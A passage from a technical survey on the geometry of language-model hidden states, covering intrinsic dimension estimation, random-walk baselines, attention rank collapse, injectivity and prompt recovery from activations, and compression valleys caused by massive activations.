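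Estimators can return a plausible value without warning when the dimension is undefined. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) finds that a slight perturbation is enough to cause this in representations that form a symmetrical pattern instead of a sample from a surface. For example, if points are spaced evenly around a circle, the two nearest neighbours of each point are equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is always 1 and TwoNN would have to divide by zero. If each point then moves along the circle by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5% of the spacing, the estimate is about 10.

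### What the estimates follow instead

Nearly equal distances also explain the rising profiles in language models. Schulte and Rügamer found that in early layers the distances to the nearest and 64th-nearest neighbours grew by similar amounts. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimated dimension. If the two nearest neighbours are typically at distances 1 and 1.2, the estimate is about 5.5. Adding 5 to both distances gives 6 and 6.2, which raises the estimate to about 30. Multiplying both by 6 instead gives 6 and 7.2, which leaves the estimate at about 5.5.

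One explanation for the growing distances between hidden states is that the vectors get longer with depth. Width cannot explain the growth, because it is 4,096 at every layer, and neither can cosine similarity between prompts, which barely changes with depth. But length alone cannot explain how the estimates change across layers, because multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. In convolutional image networks, the estimates rise in early layers even though the vectors mostly get shorter with depth.

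Schulte and Rügamer's entropy result is more informative. In both language and image models, the matrix-based entropy of the centred states rises and falls across layers much as the intrinsic dimension estimates do. They therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. However, they base this on the similarity between the curves and do not derive it, and the two measures disagree widely for some point clouds, such as the closed curve in 100 dimensions described earlier.

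Later work has begun to adopt this caution. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) uses layer profiles to study both geometry and the behaviour of its estimator. It cites Schulte and Rügamer on the difference between the estimator's behaviour and the underlying dimension.

### Dimension at a finite scale

The theorem is about distances that shrink to zero, but estimators use the distances between actual points, so the estimated dimension can rise without contradicting the theorem. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 100 units long and 0.01 units wide. Neighbours are about 0.1 units apart, so the width is too small to affect the estimate, which is about 1. A layer then stretches the width a thousandfold, to 10 units. The estimate is now about 2, although the true dimension was always 2. The change is real and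 could be useful to the model, because later layers can now separate points that had been very close together.

The zero-dimension result has the same limitation. A photograph printed in dots has dimension zero because it is a finite set of points, but it is two-dimensional at any scale larger than the gaps between the dots.

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) provide direct evidence that estimates describe real structure at a particular scale. They gave Qwen3-8B 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. With 25 nouns, for example, each noun ended 400 passages. They applied Gride to the last-token states, comparing the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to the k/2-th.

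Hidden states for the same noun lie close together, especially in early and middle layers. If k is smaller than the number of passages per noun, all k neighbours can share the same final noun, and the estimate describes how context changes that noun's state. If k is at least twice the number of passages per noun, both neighbours in the comparison belong to other nouns, and the estimate describes how nouns in general are arranged. The estimate should therefore shift from the first to the second as k rises from the number of passages per noun to twice that number. This prediction, which has no fitted parameters, matched the results at six scales from k = 16 to k = 512.

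Including more different nouns lowered the estimated dimension when the neighbours shared a noun and raised it when they did not. Comparing word classes without matching the number of different words in each can therefore reverse a conclusion. In natural text, Osman and colleagues found a much higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions, but their sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When both classes had 25 different words and 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

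When a nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension rises across layers, it can show that hidden states spread into more directions at the scale of the chosen neighbours. It does not show how many numbers are needed to describe those states. Using the same number of neighbours, k, in every layer does not keep the scale constant, because the k-th neighbour may be much further away in one layer than in another.

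### A random walk also looks low-dimensional

Reasoning trajectories need a further check because, if each hidden state is close to the one before it, the trajectory can have a low effective dimension even when every step is random.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the spectrum of a random walk, in which each position x_t is the previous position plus an independent random step:

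x_t = x_(t−1) + ξ_t

Their interest was in how a network's weights move during training, but the algebra applies to any sequence of vectors. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the k-th component holds a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²)

The first component holds 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The squares of all the shares sum to 0.4, so the participation ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5. The effective rank is about 5.1, and about 12 components hold 95% of the variance. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

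Variance concentrates in this way because a walk's steps accumulate. Its position along each component follows a cosine wave over time. The first component completes half a cycle from start to end, the second completes a full cycle, and so on. The slowest waves are the largest. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, and a reader could easily mistake that smooth arc in a plot of hidden states for a direct route from question to answer.

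Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension can also be too low. In a high-dimensional random walk, the distance between two positions grows as the square root of the number of steps between them. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore multiplies the neighbourhood's radius by about √2, as it would on a plane, so the estimate is about 2 when neighbourhoods are wide.

A low dimension is therefore not evidence of structured reasoning by itself. The values of 2.5 and 2 are also not universal thresholds, because hidden states are not literally a random walk. Each token's state starts from its own embedding, and normalisation can keep states from drifting ever further away. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyse a walk with a pull towards the centre:

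x_t = (1 − α) x_(t−1) + ξ_t

With α = 0 this is the ordinary walk, and with α = 1 the positions are independent. With α = 0.01, a walk that starts at the centre behaves like an ordinary one for about 50 steps and then stays at a roughly constant distance from the centre.

Under this pull, the participation ratio grows with the number of steps. In a high-dimensional space, it is roughly α times the number of steps once that product is large, so with α = 0.01 it is about 10 after 1,000 steps and about 100 after 10,000. A longer solution can therefore have a higher participation ratio than a shorter one even when the same process produced both.

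Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that output length strongly affected the raw statistics of trajectories from programming, mathematics and logic problems. After they removed the part of each statistic that length could predict, the remainder was still related to problem difficulty.

The choice of random comparison also matters. Jaca and colleagues compare their trajectories with independent random vectors, but even a random walk would differ from those. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein make a stronger comparison by using a random walk as the baseline. In an image network, they find that the path of the weights has a spectrum like that of a random walk, except that the first component is larger. That excess is evidence that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction. The general concentration of variance is not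 evidence of this, because a random walk also produces it.

A split-sample test can also help distinguish a low-dimensional process from a high-dimensional random walk. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), which examines the evolution of influenza viruses, proposes finding the principal components in one part of the data and testing them on the rest. If a high-dimensional random walk is split in half, the directions that dominate the first half capture little of the variance in the second. If the process consistently moves along certain directions, those directions should capture much of the variance in both halves.

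### Controls for a credible study

A study that links low dimension to reasoning should report several controls:

- Equal samples. Every condition should have the same number of hidden states and the same centring. *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020) found that local estimates can depend strongly on sample size for all the estimators it compared. When solutions differ in length, the analysis should correct for length or use matched stretches of text.
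- Similar vocabulary. The samples should have similar numbers of distinct tokens and similar counts of each, because the comparison of nouns and prepositions reversed without this.
- Several estimators and scales. At least one should be spectral and one based on neighbours. *Symmetry without a manifold* recommends checking that the distance ratios follow the expected distribution, and that the estimate is stable across scales, before treating the result as a dimension. For TwoNN, the first check means that the plot of −ln(1 − F) against ln μ is close to a straight line.
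- Outliers. The study should give results with and without tokens that have extreme activations, since a few of these can dominate a spectral measure.
- Simulated trajectories. These should have the same length, width and step covariance as the real ones, and should include walks with a pull towards the centre. Simulation is safer than the 6/(π²k²) formula, which assumes far more dimensions than steps. A 15,000-token solution in a model 4,096 wide does not meet that condition.
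- Matched text without reasoning. The same model can process a textbook passage on the same topic, with the same number of tokens and a similar vocabulary. If the passage has the same effective dimension as a worked solution, the low value reflects how the model represents that kind of text, whether or not it is solving a problem.

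## What theorems say about collapse and lost information

A theorem covers every model that meets its assumptions, whereas measurements of dimension apply only to the models and texts sampled. Theorems can therefore show when hidden states must converge and whether a model can completely lose information about its input. Some published results prove that hidden states can come arbitrarily close together, and others prove that different prompts almost never produce the same state. These results are compatible because states can be arbitrarily close without being identical, but none of them describes a deployed model exactly.

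### Why attention draws tokens together

An attention step scores each token against the tokens it can attend to, including itself. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors, which are their hidden states multiplied by a learned value matrix.

Repeated averaging reduces the differences between hidden states. Suppose two tokens have the hidden states 0 and 1, the value matrix changes nothing, and each token gives a weight of 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. The states become 0.25 and 0.75 after one layer and 0.375 and 0.625 after two, so the distance between them halves with each layer. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the process to mixing dollops of paint, which first form swirls and finally a single colour. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight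 of exactly zero, so some mixing always occurs.

Dong and colleagues proved that attention alone can collapse much faster than this. They subtract from every token the one vector that best approximates them all, and measure the size R of what remains. For L layers with H attention heads each (a head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel), their bound is

R after L layers ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) × (initial R)^(3^L), with c = 4βH/√d

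Here β limits the size of the weights, and d is the length of the vectors that attention compares to compute scores. In effect, each layer cubes R and multiplies it by c. If c is 1 and R starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. The rate is called doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

The cube arises because similar tokens have similar attention weights. If all tokens had the same weights, they would all receive the same average, and one layer would complete the collapse. The differences between their weights depend on products of two token differences, so they shrink as R². These weight differences then multiply the token differences, which gives R³.

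Even without skip connections and MLPs, the bound guarantees convergence only if R starts small enough. With c = 1 and an initial R of 2, the bound rises to 8 and then 512, so it doesn't show whether R converges. In experiments, Dong and colleagues saw pure attention collapse well outside the range where the bound guarantees it.

Their proof also requires every token to attend to every other, whereas language models use a causal mask, which hides later tokens. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that collapse still happens under a causal mask, because every token can attend to the first one. If the model's weights are bounded, their upper bound on the distance from collapse is multiplied by 1 − ε at each layer, where ε is the smallest attention weight on any unmasked token. This guarantee is weak for long texts. In a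 text of 1,000 tokens, the last token's attention weights sum to 1 across all 1,000, so ε is at most 0.001 and the bound takes at least 693 layers to halve. Actual collapse can be faster. Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through attention-only versions of BERT, an early language model, and all of them collapsed. Masks that let tokens attend only to their close neighbours slowed the collapse.

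### What the other components change

Skip connections change the result most. Dong and colleagues split a network's output into paths. At each layer, a path either passes through a head or skips the layer. Long paths decay quickly, but one path skips every layer and delivers the input unchanged. However, they show only that infinitely many settings of the weights, such as those with value matrices of zero, avoid any shrinkage, not that all settings do.

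Cirrincione's more general argument is that adding attention's output to the old vectors almost always raises the rank of a token matrix that is below full rank. But a direction counts towards rank even if the variation along it is tiny. Suppose two tokens start at (1,0) and (0,1), and each layer adds their average to both. The skip connection preserves the difference between them, but their sum doubles at every layer, so the difference becomes tiny compared with the vectors. After ten layers, the matrix still has rank 2, but the tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.999998.

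If a complete collapse gave all tokens the same vector, no later layer could separate them, because every weighted average of their value vectors would also be the same. Skip connections can prevent such a collapse but cannot reverse it.

Collapse also depends on the strength of the skip connection. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a test that multiplied the skipped vector by a number λ in a trained transformer and a trained state-space model (a design without attention). Both collapsed only when λ was close to zero. *Force without transmission* (2026) likewise collapses small transformers by weakening their skip connections. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), the scale of the initial weights matters too, and a poor choice can cause the opposite problem, in which attention concentrates on too few tokens.

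MLPs slow collapse by stretching the distances between tokens. Dong and colleagues' bound multiplies c by the largest factor by which an MLP can stretch a distance. Cirrincione considers MLPs unnecessary for preventing collapse and says they instead create directions that attention cannot build from the original embeddings.

The effect of layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard length, is more disputed. Dong and colleagues concluded that it plays no role, but their formula rescales each coordinate across all tokens instead of each token's vector. Wu and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the value matrices. Tokens still converge under fairly mild conditions if these matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, but other value matrices can keep tokens apart indefinitely.

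Their example has two tokens in a plane and a causal mask. In one version, the value matrix sends (x, y) to (x, 2x + y), and the first token sits at (0, 1), where it stays. The second token sits at (−0.5, −0.87) and gives equal weight to both tokens:

1. Its own value vector is (−0.5, −1.87), and the first token's is (0, 1).
2. Their average is (−0.25, −0.43), which has the second token's direction but half its length.
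3. Normalisation doubles the length and returns the token to (−0.5, −0.87).

The tokens remain 150 degrees apart through any number of layers. Without normalisation, the second token would keep shrinking until the first token's pull dominated. Wu and colleagues proved that arrangements that stay unchanged from layer to layer exist for every rank from one to full, although in simulations few starting points led to any particular one.

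This is consistent with Cirrincione's finding that layer normalisation does not change the rank of the token matrix, given mild conditions and no added bias. His result concerns a single step, and tokens can keep full rank at every layer while approaching a common direction.

### Collapse with context length

Rank collapse in depth comes from stacking layers. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) describes rank collapse in width, where "width" means the number of tokens, T, rather than the number of coordinates. This collapse occurs within one layer as T grows. The result is for attention with random weights, as it is before training. One singular value of the attention matrix stays near 1, and the others shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The large singular value corresponds to an average that all tokens share.

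Nait Saada and colleagues measure the effect with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For the matrix of inner products between tokens, it approaches 1 as the number of tokens, T, grows. A stable rank of 1 does not imply that the tokens converge to a single point, although they describe the result that way. Suppose the standard deviation of the attention weights in their model equals the mean. Each token's output then has a part shared with all the others and an individual part of about the same length, so two tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, however long the text is. The stable rank still approaches 1 because the shared parts all point the same way, while the individual parts spread over roughly T directions. With 1,000 tokens, it is already within about 0.002 of 1.

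The proposed remedy, subtracting 1/T from every attention weight, removes the vector that the tokens share, and the stable rank then grows in proportion to T. So in this model, width collapse arises largely because an uncentred measure does not subtract that shared vector. Tokens do merge if attention is almost uniform, but training can make it far from uniform.

### Different texts with nearly the same final state

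A model can also fail to distinguish two whole texts. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a text of n tokens with the same text with its last token repeated once. They assume that hidden states are bounded and that the influence of position on attention fades to zero with distance. Under these assumptions, the last-token states of the two texts become arbitrarily close as n grows. They call this representational collapse.

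The proof works because one more token barely changes an average over many tokens. Attention scores are bounded, so no single token can keep a fixed share of the weight as the text grows. Skip connections do not separate the two texts, because both end in the same token and therefore carry the same vector forward. The next layer then starts with nearly identical last-token states, and the same argument applies to it.

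The theorem does not give a length at which this becomes a problem, and sharply focused attention can postpone it. If a token's score is 10 higher than the others', it gets as much weight as about 22,000 (e^10) of them combined. Among 22,000 other tokens, one copy of it receives half the weight and two copies receive two-thirds, so the averages still differ clearly. The theorem also depends on its assumption about position. Barbero and colleagues show that if the scores alternate between 1 and 0 in one text and between 0 and 1 in another, the two sets of weights stay different at any length.

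Measurements in Gemma 7B, an open model, show the effect. When the prompt asked the model to count a run of about 50 ones, adding another one changed the last-layer state by close to the smallest difference the number format can hold. With varied digits, the states also converged, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

Behaviour was consistent with this, although the test used a different model, Gemini 1.5. The model was asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came at the start. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a one also helped a great deal, which suggests that the zero was still available somewhere in the model. Unlike the pairs in the theorem, a string ending in a zero and a string of all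 ones differ in their final digit, so the theorem does not directly explain the errors.

A second result in the same paper sets an upper limit on how strongly an early token can affect the final state. The limit adds up all the routes from the token through successive attention steps. Early tokens have many routes and the last token has only one, which may be why the zero at the start was easier to report. The calculation treats attention weights as fixed, and a token with weak influence still has some effect on the final state.

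### A rounding example

Computers store each coordinate with limited precision, so states that are close but distinct can become identical. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart.

Suppose an attention head averages n ones and a single zero with equal weights. The result is n/(n + 1), which differs for every n. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives:

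| Number of ones | Exact average | Stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.9444 | 242/256 |
| 18 | 0.9474 | 243/256 |
| 19 | 0.9500 | 243/256 |
| 73 to 101 | 0.9865 to 0.9902 | 253/256 |
| 511 or more | 0.9980 or more | 1 |

The first consecutive lengths to merge are n = 18 and n = 19. All 29 lengths from 73 to 101 have the same stored value. From 511 onwards, the stored average equals that of a text with no zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, which has 24 significant binary digits, no consecutive lengths can merge before n = 4,095.

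The loss also depends on which quantity the head computes. If it computed the share of zeros instead, the result would be 1/(n + 1). Bfloat16 numbers are closer together near zero, so no two consecutive lengths would round to the same value before n = 180. The two quantities carry the same information in exact arithmetic. A hidden state also has thousands of other coordinates that might record the length. The example therefore shows how rounding can erase a count, but not that a trained model must lose it at 18.

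### Why different prompts almost never collide

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for models with randomly chosen initial weights and ordinary training, the function from prompts to last-token states is injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts always give different states. This seems to be the opposite of what Dong and colleagues proved, but they treat hidden states as arbitrary points in a continuous space, while this theorem considers only the finite set of prompts that fit in the model's context.

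The argument relies on real-analytic functions, which are smooth enough that a power series describes them near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume, such as isolated points on a line or curves in a plane. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose two different prompts. The squared distance between their last-token states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, because every component of the model is.
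2. Find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in an earlier token, for example, one head can attend almost entirely to that token. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere, so the weights that make the two states equal have no volume.
3. Repeat this for every pair of prompts. There are finitely many pairs, so the weights that cause any collision still have no volume, and random initial weights avoid them with probability one.
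4. Show that training preserves this. A gradient step can bend or stretch a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume onto a set without any.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and two prompts have the states w and w². The states collide only if w is exactly 0 or 1, which a random draw from a continuous distribution never produces in practice. But if w is 0.999, the states are only about 0.001 apart, so the theorem does not guarantee any minimum distance.

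Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts taken from web pages, encyclopaedia articles and code, and found no collisions among the about 5 billion pairs per model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every vocabulary token to each, and found no collisions among 343 billion pairs. That total is ten times the number of token pairs in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of the models tested, so each comparison was between two extensions of the same prompt that differ only in their last token. Skip connections carry that difference directly to the final state. The search therefore did not test the hard case that Barbero and colleagues describe, in which the last tokens match.

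### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also built SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states at one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until the model produces the observed first state, then keeps that token and searches for each later token in the same way. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, and usually far fewer because gradients guide the search. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each.

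However, SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle to recover the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction, counting a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also used the states at every position to recover ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer. Exact recovery rose from 66.9% to 97.5% when they doubled the optimisation steps and checked up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The hidden states held the same information in both searches, so a failure to decode something does not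 prove that it is missing.

### Distinct, far apart and usable

In exact arithmetic, the theorems of Barbero and Nikolaou can both hold for the same model, because a distance can approach zero without reaching it. For example, the averages n/(n + 1) are all different, but they get arbitrarily close together as n grows.

Rounding breaks the guarantee that states are distinct. A bfloat16 state with 4,096 coordinates has at most 2^65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last-token state. Nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish, so searches of ordinary text do not find them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the theorem from hidden states to next-token probabilities, also notes that real weights and activations have finite precision.

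Whether rounding merges two states depends on the distance between them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) defines the margin of a set of prompts as the smallest distance between any two of their states. If every state moves by less than half the margin, no two can merge. Larger moves can merge the closest pair by sending both states to the midpoint between them. If states have 4,096 coordinates, rounding every coordinate to a grid therefore merges none of them as long as the grid spacing is less than 1/64 of the margin. To guarantee this for the margin of 0.62 that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama's last layer, the spacing would have to be below about 0.01.

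Von Strauss tested this on sampled English texts. Rounding the hidden states to bfloat16 or 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deep layers. The largest coordinate in each layer set the grid spacing for all the others, so a few extreme values may have made the rounding unusually coarse. He also shows that training preserves injectivity under fairly general conditions, but his proof excludes clipped or low-precision weight updates, which are common in practice.

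Von Strauss also reports that the distance between states, divided by the number of tokens that differ, shrinks as texts get longer. Two unrelated texts of 500 tokens differ in nearly every position, so this ratio falls with length even if the distance stays the same. The result is therefore weaker evidence of lost information than it seems. After he adjusted for vector length, the margins themselves changed little with text length.

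Later layers may be unable to use a difference even if it survives rounding. If a carried digit changes a hidden state by 0.001, later layers must amplify that difference a thousandfold to bring it to one unit, while amplifying irrelevant differences less. SIPIT avoids this problem because it can rerun the model on every candidate token, whereas the next layer has only one pass and a fixed set of weights. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) therefore treats the signal an outsider can recover from a state as separate from the directions the model uses for prediction.

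### What follows for a model that is reasoning

Dong and colleagues proved that collapse occurs when a fixed text passes through more and more layers of attention without skip connections, MLPs or normalisation. A model that writes a longer solution has these components, and it adds tokens while keeping the same number of layers. A low-dimensional reasoning trajectory is therefore not evidence of the collapse they proved. The theorem explains why attention needs such components, but it can't be used to predict how far apart the states in a particular trained model will be.

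Representational collapse is more relevant to long solutions because it depends on the number of tokens. Barbero and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought reasoning does not remove the problem, and Gemini's counting still worsened with length when they asked it to work step by step. But their theorem compares texts that end in a repeated token. A model that writes "17, 18, 19" as it counts has its latest total in a recent token, so it does not have to infer the total from an average over many tokens. If it still miscounts, the theorem alone cannot explain the error. The theorem also does not cover the reasoning loops that Duan and colleagues studied, in which whole passages repeat instead of a single token.

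The result of Nikolaou and colleagues also applies to partly written solutions, since a question followed by half an answer is a longer prompt. In exact arithmetic, two solutions that differ in one carried digit almost surely lead to different last-token states, so a narrow point cloud does not show that the model has erased the digit. Nikolaou and colleagues also say that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. That holds for the idealised model, but a probe can fail because the difference is too small, or encoded in too complex a way, for the model itself to use, which would still be degradation.

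Injectivity holds under both degradation and task-specific compression, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. A more informative test would compare solutions that differ in one needed fact and measure whether the distance between their hidden states is large relative to rounding error and to the variation caused by irrelevant wording.

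## Dimension from layer to layer in trained models

In the middle layers of trained language models, the estimated intrinsic dimension of the hidden states often peaks, while their matrix-based entropy often drops to its lowest values. Both can occur in the same model because the two measures describe different sets of hidden states. The drop in entropy also comes mostly from one token per prompt.

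### A peak across many prompts

Cheng and colleagues found that estimated intrinsic dimension peaked across the layers of all five models they studied: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. They applied Gride to the last-token states of short sequences from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The estimates were on the order of ten, far below the models' width. For the reasons Schulte and Rügamer give, these estimates reflect how the states spread at the scale of the chosen neighbours, not their true intrinsic dimension.

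The peak depends on a trained model processing ordered text. Pythia had no peak before training, and its dimension estimates grew at every layer as training went on. For the shuffled text described earlier, the estimates stayed low throughout the network. The shuffled text has the same word frequencies as ordinary text, so a change in the variety of final words cannot explain the difference. These results do not show that the model needs the extra dimensions.

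The peak coincides with a change in which texts lie close together. Cheng and colleagues measure this with the information imbalance between two layers:

1. For each text, find its nearest neighbour at the first layer.
2. Rank all the texts by their distance from it at the second layer, and note that neighbour's rank.
3. Average these ranks and divide by half the number of texts.

An imbalance near 0 means that nearest neighbours in one layer stay close in the other, while a value near 1 means their ranks in the other layer are no better than random. With 10,000 texts, a value of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500. The imbalance from each layer to the input layer was highest around the dimension peak, so texts that were neighbours at the peak had often been far apart at the input.

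Probes suggest that the information in the hidden states changed around the start of the peak. They became much worse at recovering sentence length and worse at identifying which words a sentence contained. Meanwhile, they reached or came close to their best accuracy at detecting scrambled word order, out-of-place words and clauses in an implausible order. Some information thus became harder to decode even as dimension rose.

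Accuracy on the word-content task rose again after the peak, so the words must have remained available somewhere in the model.

The information needed for two practical tasks was also still present after dimension fell from its peak. Linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments reached their full accuracy within the peak and kept it in later layers. For these tasks, the drop in dimension looks more like task-specific compression than degradation.

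Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with average surprisal, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, a higher peak was weakly associated with lower surprisal (rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.09). An earlier peak was more strongly associated with lower surprisal (0.65 between onset and surprisal, p = 0.01). However, the 15 combinations involve only five models, so they are not independent, and OPT's unusually late peak may account for much of the second correlation.

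### The peak does not track accuracy

A higher peak in intrinsic dimension does not always come with higher accuracy. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8b 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and used Gride to estimate the dimension of the last-token hidden states. The estimate rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to a peak around layer 16. The peak was 14 with no worked examples in the prompt, 16.5 with five examples, and 21 after fine-tuning on similar questions. The fine-tuned model had about the same accuracy as the original model with five examples.

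The two methods also grouped the questions differently. With five examples, the early layers grouped questions by subject. The match between groups and subjects reached 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. With fine-tuning, the groups in later layers instead matched the answer letters A to D more closely.

After layer 16, dimension fell sharply within three layers, and the number of groups dropped to between 10 and 20. This fall is plausibly task-specific compression because, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no questions, the final state no longer has to encode the subject when the model only has to print its answer. The peak before the fall is not essential for answering questions. Llama2-7b had no peak, but it still scored above chance, and its groups changed in the same two phases.

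Mabrok reports similar peaks in six smaller models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. TwoNN gave values from 19.2 in the smallest GPT-2 to 22.1 in Pythia-1B, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. The profile is widest in the middle, although he calls it an hourglass. Unlike the other clouds, his pools the hidden states at every position in many passages, about 1,800 per layer. With so few points, TwoNN underestimates high dimensions more than low ones, which may make the six models look more alike than they are.

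Some profiles also rise near the output. Cheng and colleagues found a second peak there, usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo. This late peak may partly reflect a change in what the estimator compares. In the noun experiment by Osman and colleagues, nearly all of a state's neighbours in the early and middle layers shared its final noun. In the last layers, only 20–40% did when the sample contained many different nouns. With a fixed number of neighbours, the estimator can therefore measure variation in the context of one word in the middle of the network and variation between words at the end. In that experiment, a marked late peak appeared only when the number of neighbours was close to the number of passages per noun.

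### A valley within each prompt

Skean and colleagues measured the matrix-based entropy of all the token states in one prompt. In Pythia-410M, it fell steeply in the middle layers and recovered towards the end, a pattern known as a compression valley. Larger Pythia models had deeper valleys. BERT, which can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, kept its entropy high in every layer. Entropy also depended on the input. Repeated tokens lowered Pythia's entropy in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it mainly in the first few.

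Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from the ones before it. Among five image models, only AIM, which predicts image patches in order, had a similar valley. But autoregressive training alone is not enough to produce a deep valley, because Mamba, a language model without attention, is also trained this way and its entropy was much flatter across layers.

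They also link the valley to the advantage of middle layers on embedding tasks, such as text classification and clustering. A layer that discards noise and keeps meaning would have lower entropy and better embeddings. The comparison between models does not support this explanation very well, because middle layers also beat the last layer in the architectures without a deep valley.

Within each layer, the outputs of attention and the MLP were only mildly compressed before the model added them to the residual stream. Entropy dropped markedly after the addition. Skean and colleagues suggest that residual connections filter out noise, but an extremely large vector already in the residual stream would produce the same result.

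### How one token can dominate the spectrum

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) identifies such a vector. In many models, a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state become thousands of times larger than normal after the early layers. These values are called massive activations. The same token usually becomes an attention sink, meaning that many heads give it a large share of their attention regardless of the text.

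They prove that a massive activation forces entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α measure how closely the other tokens align with the first, from 0 if they are all perpendicular to it to 1 if they all lie along the same line. The largest singular value σ₁ of the matrix of hidden states then satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

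The proof takes three steps:

1. For any direction, project every token onto it and add up the squared lengths of the projections. The largest total that any direction can give is σ₁².
2. Choose the direction of the first token. That token contributes its full squared length, M.
3. Each other token contributes its squared length times the squared cosine of its angle to the first. These contributions add up to αR. The best direction must give at least as large a total as this one.

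The sum of all the squared singular values is M + R. With c = M/R, the largest one therefore holds a share of at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

Entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other directions. If the matrix has rank r, a large first token therefore limits the entropy to

H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Their effective rank, computed from squared singular values without centring, is 100. Adding a first token whose vector has length 100 and is perpendicular to all the others gives M = 10,000, R = 100 and α = 0, so p is 100/101, or about 0.99. The entropy is then 0.10, and the effective rank falls to e^0.10, or about 1.1.

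| Cloud | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| 100 ordinary tokens | 100 |
| The same tokens plus a first token of length 100 | 1.1 |
| All 101 tokens after centring | 1.1 |
| All 101 tokens after rescaling each to length 1 | 101 |

Each of the 100 ordinary tokens has the same vector in every row except the centred one, where they have all shifted by the same amount. The distances between them never change, so the model has not lost any distinction between them. Centring removed the shared vector in an earlier example, but it does not help here because only one token contains the large vector.

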